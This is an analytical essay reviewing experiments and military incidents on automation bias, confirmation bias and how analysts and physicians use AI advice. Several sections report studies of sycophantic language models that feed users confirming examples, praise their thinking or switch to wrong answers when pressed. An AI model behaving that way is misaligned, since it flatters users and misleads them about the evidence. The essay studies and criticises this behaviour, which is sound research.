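The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that it had weakened the bias. They based this on the six-point figure from the first analysis, which was 6.5 points without the countdown and 5.6 with it. But that figure falls whenever people move further towards the AI, whether or not it agrees with them, so the drop probably reflects the same increase in reliance. To show that pressure weakened confirmation bias, they needed to repeat the second analysis separately for hurried and unhurried estimates.

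### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the largest experiment on military decisions, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with either ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

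Participants changed their answer after 23% of the advice. The researchers estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

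The lower figure for people with the most background depends on few participants. Only 25 of about 9,000 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. The measure also counts people who changed their answers to follow good advice together with those who followed bad advice, so it doesn't isolate automation bias.

Many participants had good reason to want advice. The average participant identified 2.65 of five aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by following an adviser, and an adviser with extensive training sounds likely to be better. Participants could not have known that even the highly trained advisers were right only at random. People who got every practice round right changed their answer about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

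The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure by itself. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined a shorter time limit with images that completely hid one identifying feature. The harder rounds also always came last, when participants may have been tired or bored.

### West Point cadets and the public

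Three years after the original survey, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to the 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment aged 25 or younger who had been to university. Their analysis of errors included only AI advice from the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. The researchers' regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, gives 8.3% and 18.2% for what appears to be the same behaviour. Most of the gap comes from what they divided by. The lower figures are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The regression uses only the rounds with wrong advice:

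| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times they followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The higher figures better describe the danger to someone whose machine has just made a mistake. They are probably still too low for people who first answered correctly, because in some of the wrong-advice rounds the participant had already given the machine's wrong answer and so could not switch to it. On either calculation, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

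The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. A person who recognises a friendly aircraft has strong evidence against a machine's identification of it as an enemy, which a person who is guessing lacks. The difference between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

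The timing of the surveys also matters. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and in between chatbots had introduced many people to AI systems whose wrong answers sound confident. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little and that the aircraft task had not changed. Both may be true, but young Americans in 2025, even without military training, could still have been warier of a machine's advice than young people in 2022. Comparing the cadets with civilian students at an American university in 2025 would have addressed this problem and removed differences between countries, since the public sample came from nine.

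The public and the cadets did differ in their attitudes to AI. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Doubts about AI would make people follow wrong advice less often, even if they were no better at recognizing it.

Some evidence suggests that the cadets distinguished between advisers. They changed their answer nearly twice as often when the adviser had extensive testing and training as when it was still being tested, while the matched public group responded almost equally to both. The cadets' behaviour is reasonable for someone who has only the adviser's description to go on. An analyst who knows how thoroughly a classifier has been tested on night photographs could use that information in the same way.

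These results can't show whether advice narrowed the set of hypotheses participants considered. The screen always offered two answers, "friendly" and "enemy", so nobody could forget one. A real air-defence crew might also have to consider an airliner off its usual route or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

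### Rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. But these percentages also seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was wrong. The 702 members of the public each did five easier rounds, about 45% of them with AI advice. That makes about 1,580 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. If half of the advice was correct, the public "rejected" 718 of about 796 correct recommendations, or 90%, and the cadets 229 of about 258, or 89%.

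The finding that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations that contradicted them is hard to believe. The researchers say they looked for cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that they counted everyone who kept an answer. A cadet who answered "friendly", received the correct recommendation "friendly" and kept that answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Because the cadets identified more aircraft correctly by themselves than the other group did, correct advice would have agreed with them more often. The two groups could therefore have similar totals even if they reacted very differently to correct advice that contradicted them.

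Keeping one's own answer looks more like a general reluctance to take advice than a dislike of algorithms, since people also undervalue advice from other people. Neither the cadets nor the matched public group changed their answers less often for the AI than for the human analyst. In the full sample of 9,000, Horowitz and Kahn found that people preferred the human when both advisers had extensive training and the AI when neither did.

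Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from experiments in which people see an algorithm make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) showed some participants a statistical model's forecasts, including its errors, before they chose whether to bet on the model's forecasts or a human's. These participants were less willing to bet on the model than those who hadn't seen its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

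In several experiments, however, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people who had not seen an algorithm make mistakes gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The exception was a group of professionals who made forecasts in their work on US national security. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

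## Experiments with language models as assistants

The aids in the cockpit, pathology and aircraft experiments gave the same output whatever the user believed. A language model's output depends on the question, whose wording often reveals the answer the user expects. The model also gives reasons in fluent prose, and it can shift towards the user's view during a conversation. These features could reduce the number of explanations an analyst considers, but a model can also suggest one the analyst has missed.

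No published experiment appears to have counted the explanations that intelligence analysts consider with and without a language model. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, came closest. They gave 29 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of sarin. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions and judge how likely various statements were. Fourteen had a tool that used a language model to answer questions and summarise articles, and 15 had only a keyword search.

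The researchers scored both groups against seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average. The soldiers with the AI tool scored higher overall, and their probabilities were closer to the analysts'. The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that required arguing from less clear material.

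Two trick questions exposed a weakness in the tool. One asked for the signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas. There were none, but the tool returned a passage that seemed to fit. An analyst who asks "What suggests this convoy is preparing to attack?" could likewise receive a list of details that suggest an attack, even if the same articles contain better evidence of an exercise. Newer models may be better at rejecting a false premise, but a question about one explanation still does little to prompt them to discuss the others.

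### A rule-discovery game with a chatbot

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot's examples follow the user's theory. They adapted Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which people tend to test sequences that fit their own guess about the rule. Wason's participants proposed their own sequences, but in the new version a chatbot supplied them. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it.

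The 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, stated what they thought the rule was, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they stated a rule and a confidence again. After a third sequence they gave their final answers. The true rule was simply "even numbers", and the chatbot's instructions differed between groups:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
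|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, ignoring the participant's theory | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's theory | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's theory | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule.

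A participant who guessed "even numbers increasing by 2" might see 8-10-12 and mistakenly feel surer. Suppose the game uses only even numbers from 2 to 20. Eight sequences fit "increasing by 2", from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20, while 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) fit "any even numbers". If the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that obey the true rule, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would be 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one, so the participant should multiply the odds on the narrow rule by 125.

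But if the chatbot picks a sequence to fit what the participant has just said, the chance of 8-10-12 is 1 in 8 whichever rule is true, so the sequence is not evidence for either rule. A participant who doesn't know how the chatbot chose it will still multiply the odds by 125, and by 15,625 in total after a second such sequence. The participant is reasoning correctly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot's method, so the mistake can happen without confirmation bias.

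Batista and Griffiths also prove that, on average, such examples leave a group's beliefs where they started. Suppose 60 of 100 analysts think a convoy is on a training exercise, 40 expect an attack, and each asks a model for past cases that match their view. Even if every case the model cites is genuine, both groups become more confident while the share of analysts who are right stays the same.

The random sequences probably worked best because participants saw only two new sequences, and one random sequence could rule out several theories. For example, 14-4-20 rules out "increasing by 2" and every other rule that requires increasing numbers. The sequence 2-8-14 also rules out "increasing by 2", but it still fits "increasing even numbers". Evidence that contradicts a person's favourite theory may therefore just lead them to a similar one.

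In the experiment, the difference between chatbots that contradicted people's theories and chatbots that confirmed them was too small to rule out chance, although the difference between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 was large and clear. In the random group, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, which may distort the confidence figures. Nobody played without a chatbot, so the results show that some chatbots are worse than others, but not whether people would have done better alone.

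Leaving the whole search for explanations to a model would not necessarily help. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), language models played 1,200 rule-discovery games, and the models that mostly tested cases they expected to fit their hypotheses succeeded less often.

### Whether agreement pushes people further

Several experiments have found that agreeable models make people surer of themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 804 people read about personal conflicts in which most outsiders thought one party was in the wrong. Participants took that party's role and read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or reflected the outsiders' view. Those who read the endorsement considered themselves more in the right. Endorsement had the same effect when people discussed conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. Batista and Griffiths describe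 an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that such studies often compare one specially instructed model with another. This comparison can't show how ordinary AI affects someone who would otherwise have decided alone. They add that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included decisions made without a chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

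The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but it didn't drive people further apart than no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would widen the gap.

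The other 38% of considerations may explain the result. People's views moved closer together when the chatbot presented more opposing arguments and more facts, and on questions with a correct answer the ordinary chatbot made them slightly more accurate. In the number game, a chatbot that chose only fitting sequences gave participants nothing that could have changed their minds. Contrary evidence in the reply is therefore what matters for an analyst, and even a polite or flattering reply may contain plenty of it. But the decisions in this experiment came with possible answers, so participants did not have to think of an explanation themselves.

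Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that a model's instructions made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, whose instructions ranged from putting accuracy first to agreeing. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. They also rated their version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other groups rated theirs.

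That dislike matters because the accurate version was much more likely to stay correct when a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer. It answered 82% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic. An agency that chose its software by asking analysts which tool they liked could therefore end up with one that switches to wrong answers when users press for them. Still, people don't seem to want ever more agreement, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

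### Wrong answers with reasons attached

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how errors in a language model's advice affected 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

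Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. After statistical adjustment, the group with planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower, and its first-choice diagnoses were right 18 points less often. Those averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points and correct first choices by about 37 points on the cases they affected.

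Some of that loss reflects good advice that the second group didn't get. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't separate physicians misled by the errors from those who would have failed anyway. The score also combined the list of diagnoses with the reasoning about them, so it can't show whether physicians stopped considering the right diagnosis or considered it and rejected it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that a model's assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. It also describes an experiment suggesting that automation bias can occur without fluent language. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. After that,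 very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Citations pose a more specific danger than fluent prose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a language model's answers with its cited sources. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

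The harm came when the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In these cases, physicians who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25, while those who thought at least one source supported it did so only 8 times out of 23. Relying on citations was generally reasonable, because the model was right on 93% of questions where most physicians saw support and 66% of the others. However, the physicians themselves decided what counted as support, so those who were already wavering may have been more likely to see it.

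A genuine source can also support one answer without ruling out others. For example, a report that the freighter carried hardened steel would not rule out dual-use machinery, and checking that the citation is accurate would not prompt an analyst to consider that possibility.

### Accepting the advice that agrees

The physicians in these trials often changed their minds, but professionals in other studies mostly accepted AI advice that agreed with them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports that psychologists in an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan preferred recommendations that matched their own judgement and trusted them more. Rosbach and colleagues note that the psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

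Explanations of an AI system's output don't necessarily overcome confirmation bias. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and others in which clinicians decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The clinicians used the AI system's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. In another study, teachers were reluctant to accept AI recommendations that contradicted what they believed about their students.

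Trusting advice more when it agrees with you can be rational. Suppose an analyst is right 70% of the time and a model 80%, they make independent errors, and there are only two possible answers. The answer is right about 90% of the time when they agree, and the model is right about 63% of the time when they disagree. The analyst should have more confidence in a matching answer, but should usually switch when the model disagrees. Accepting only matching advice becomes a bias when the analyst knows these figures and still refuses to switch. If the analyst has told a chatbot which answer they expect, its errors are no longer independent of the analyst's, and the 90% figure doesn't hold.

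### Longer lists of diagnoses

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that a language model can add to the explanations people consider. Twenty physicians worked on 302 difficult published cases, two to a case. Each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using internet searches and other references. The other could also use AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical reasoning. The suggested first question to AMIE was "What are the top 10 most likely diagnoses and why".

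| | With searches | With AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with the correct diagnosis before help | 36% | 31% |
| Lists with the correct diagnosis after help | 44% | 52% |
| Cases in which help added the correct diagnosis | 37 | 73 |
| Cases in which the correct diagnosis dropped off the list | 12 | 11 |
| Average length of the list after help | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first after help | 24% | 25% |

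McDuff and colleagues compare the AMIE group's final result with an unaided figure of 36%. Judging by the numbers of cases gained and lost, 36% was the search group's starting point, and the AMIE group started at about 31%. The gain from AMIE was therefore about 20 percentage points, compared with 8 from searching. Physicians in both groups took just over seven minutes on average to revise a list.

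The additions were useful, since specialists who knew the full cases judged the lists made with AMIE more complete and more appropriate. These ratings come much closer to measuring the hypothesis set than error counts do. AMIE helped physicians include the correct diagnosis in their lists, but those who used it were hardly better at ranking it first than those who searched. A commander who reads only the analyst's leading explanation would therefore benefit little from the more complete list.

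On its own, AMIE included the correct diagnosis in 59% of its lists, so the physicians left out some correct suggestions. Interviews suggested that they had anchored on their own first lists. They also reported that follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence didn't support, a danger that sycophancy also poses. Everyone had to write a list, so the task could not show what happens when a busy physician wants a single answer.

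Access to a good model does not always help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six cases, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. A model can evidently produce a good analysis that its users ignore or fail to ask for.

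### When everyone consults the same model

Even if each analyst's list gets longer, an agency could end up with fewer explanations overall. Three analysts working alone might each list six explanations and cover twelve between them. If they all used the same model, each might list eight, but the lists could overlap so much that together they covered fewer than twelve.

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers judged more creative, but the stories were more alike. Barrett Anderson, Jash Shah and Max Kreminski (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each produced more ideas than people who used a different creativity aid, but the ideas differed less from one user to another. Unlike a story, an intelligence question can have a correct answer, so the loss of variety is an improvement if analysts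 converge on an explanation because they saw decisive evidence in a model's output.

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter et al., 2024), a small experiment on policy analysis, is closer to intelligence work. Four experts identified the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 before they started, and two worked without it. The pair with the list agreed on 12 topics, while the other pair agreed on 27. The first pair mostly merged or deleted the model's suggestions instead of adding their own. All four experts later agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which the model had missed entirely, such as policing and surveillance.

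The gap between 12 and 27 exaggerates the difference, because the two pairs combined their lists differently. Working separately, the two experts with suggestions found 14 and 12 topics, six of them shared, for a total of 20 different topics. The two without suggestions found 14 and 21, with eight shared, for a total of 27. The overlap was about 30% in both pairs, so these results don't suggest that the model made its users' lists more alike. But the experiment included only four people, who seem to have read different interviews, so it can't show whether the model had this effect.

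In a second stage, the same experts used the final list to label paragraphs from new interviews. They worked more than twice as fast when they could see the model's labels. They also agreed with the model more, keeping 71% of its labels, compared with the 44% that experts chose independently without seeing them.

### Why some designs add explanations and others lose them

Three differences between these experiments could explain their opposite results:

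| Experiment | What the model supplied | Had people answered first? | Did the model know their answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths, ordinary chatbot | One example at a time | Yes | Yes | Few found the rule |
| Choi and colleagues | A list of 22 topics | No | No | Fewer topics |
| McDuff and colleagues | Usually a list of ten diagnoses | Yes | Only if they typed it in | Longer and better lists |

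Neither asking for a list nor thinking first is enough to prevent narrowing. Choi and colleagues' experts received a list and still found fewer topics, and the players of the number game stated a theory before every new sequence. The physicians using AMIE thought first and also received a list, and the model could produce its ten diagnoses without knowing which ones they favoured. Because the physicians had already written their own lists, the model's suggestions could add to those lists more easily than replace them.

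Whether people consult AI before or after forming their own opinion may affect the variety of explanations they consider more than their accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders with physicians, and both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. A good model's first answer is often right, so seeing it early can raise accuracy even if the physician then thinks of fewer alternatives. The danger is greatest when that answer is wrong, as in the cases with planted errors.

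These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, models and participants. Researchers could test the three differences separately by giving analysts the same case and varying whether they list their own explanations first, whether they ask the model for one explanation or ten, and whether the model sees their view. They would also need to vary the deadline. In one experiment that *What's the Difference?* cites, people who had 25 seconds rejected wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10 seconds. Listing explanations first also takes time, so a hurried analyst may skip it and ask the model for a single answer.

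## Past crises: how crews and analysts handled warnings

The outcome of four military crises depended on how a crew or duty officer handled an automated warning or identification system. In a fifth case, the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons, analysts narrowed their explanations with no such system and no countdown.

| Case | What the equipment showed | What people concluded | Time to decide |
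|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft sending a civilian code | A fighter descending to attack | Under four minutes |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 2003 | A missile aimed at the battery | The same | About one minute |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets marked "unknown" | Enemy cruise missiles | Unclear from public accounts |
| Stanislav Petrov, 1983 | Five American nuclear missiles | A false alarm | Minutes |
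| Iraq estimate, 2002 | No automated warning | Active weapons programmes | Three weeks, after years of study |

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and his attention was on the gunboats for most of that time.

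Warships identify aircraft partly through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded a civilian code and a steady climb. But early in the flight, a separate console briefly showed a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the console kept querying the area around the airport until its operator moved the setting by hand. The operator announced an F-14. The military code never reappeared, but the sailors tracking the aircraft were now convinced it was a fighter.

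In the last minute, a sailor who relayed information about aircraft began calling out that this one was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the altitude on his console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of his colleagues. The large displays Rogers was watching could not show current altitude.

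A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist explained the false reports as "scenario fulfillment", in which a person unconsciously distorts information to fit a scenario they already believe. This would be an extreme form of confirmation bias. The investigators also suggested a simpler explanation, that the sailor had confused range with altitude or that others had mistaken his ranges for altitudes. The figures fit this well. The aircraft was supposedly losing 1,000 feet per mile, and the sailor remembered it at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, mistaken for thousands of feet, would sound like that descent. Both explanations could be true, since people who expect an attack are less likely to notice the confusion.

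One officer jumped to his feet and correctly suggested "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody seems to have examined the possibility any further. Rogers did hold fire when his adviser wanted to shoot at 20 miles, because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm a fighter.

One reason may be that the crew could reconcile almost any evidence with an attack. An F-14 could fly with its radar off, send a civilian code or hide in an airline corridor. Each explanation was reasonable on its own, because Iranian fighters threatening US ships that April had sent no code. But evidence that fits both an attacker and an airliner can't distinguish between them. The analysts in Tolcott's experiment similarly dismissed contrary reports as enemy deception.

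Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official record does not support that description. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. The record also does not show that anyone saw on a screen that the aircraft was climbing and dismissed the reading, as a person with algorithm aversion might. Confirmation bias fits better, although a misleading console reading helped create the crew's mistaken belief. More reliance on automation might have prevented the disaster, since the investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data in the ship's command system.

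It is less certain whether the false reports of a descent caused the shooting. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. He also argued that, without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and probably still have fired.

A second American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew thought the plane was an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged that it posed no threat to his ship. But the Sides was not in the gun battle, and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

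### The Patriot losses of 2003

In March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait made the opposite mistake to the Vincennes crew and believed too much of what their system showed. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar. The crew shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both people on board. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading directly towards the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, received no answer and fired.

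The query tested only one alternative, that the aircraft was friendly and had a working transponder. The lack of a reply could not rule out a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and British investigators concluded that the Tornado's was broken. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed, but if the target had been a real missile, the delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

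Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, diagnosed automation bias but warned against blaming the operators too much. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. They practised routine drills in a culture of trusting the system "without question". A crew member who had never heard of the fault had little reason to suspect it. The Army had the test results, so the charge of automation bias is stronger against the Army than against this crew.

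The training might have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in Iraq and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken one in 5,000 of those flights for a missile, crews would have seen about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost half of their missile warnings would have been wrong. US Patriot units actually fired on eleven targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

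The second was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died in April 2003. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement added little evidence if all three relied on the same kind of software.

### USS Gettysburg and the jets it did not recognise

The crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, trusted identification equipment that was not working. On 22 December 2024, the ship fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed the first jet, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the second. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and missiles at the American ships that night. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew had identified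 the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

The Gettysburg's crew had apparently ruled out friendly aircraft before the jets came near. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the navy's 152-page investigation, reports that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The investigators also blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and a data link called Link 16 were working properly. Both had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down.

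Because the crew didn't know about the IFF faults, a missing reply seemed to be much stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose a working IFF system gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly jets and never from a missile. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply. If faults reduce the replies to 50 in 100, a missile is only twice as likely to give no reply.

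This resembles an error of omission. But the public accounts don't establish whether software or a person first identified the jet as a missile, so it's unclear whether the crew followed a wrong automated classification, as the Patriot crew did.

The mistake also continued after the first contrary evidence arrived. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer responsible did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Confirmation bias could explain the delay, but so could a breakdown in communication, since The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

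U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the other ships. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that crews in the group often worked long shifts on little sleep. A senior officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, which suggests that better training would not have been enough.

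### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer famous for doubting a machine, was on duty just after midnight on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system called Oko reported an American missile launch and then four more. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, explains that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the country was on alert for retaliation.

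Automation bias and confirmation bias could have combined in Petrov's case, because a machine was reporting an attack that his country already feared. But he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He said in later interviews that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had found nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

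His first reason was sound. Suppose that on any given night there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of an American attack, that one attack in ten would begin with only five missiles, and that the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting five. A report of five missiles would then be about 100 times as likely to be false as true. Petrov could judge that a malfunction was more likely than an attack without knowing the exact figures.

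Still, one correct decision can't show that Petrov's reliance on the warning system was calibrated. An officer who rejected every alert would have made the same choice that night, and people would remember Petrov very differently if the missiles had been real. He also gave his reasons years later, when he knew he had been right.

### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks, which was quick for such a document, but they had been studying Iraq for more than a decade.

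The US Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that a shared assumption had led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof of weapons and to play down evidence against them. A presidential commission described a clear example the following year. Analysts believed activity at suspected chemical sites was increasing, partly because satellite photographs showed more lorries there. But the satellites had also begun photographing the sites more often. If one photograph in ten shows a lorry, 20 photographs will show about two and 60 will show about six, even if nothing on the ground has changed.

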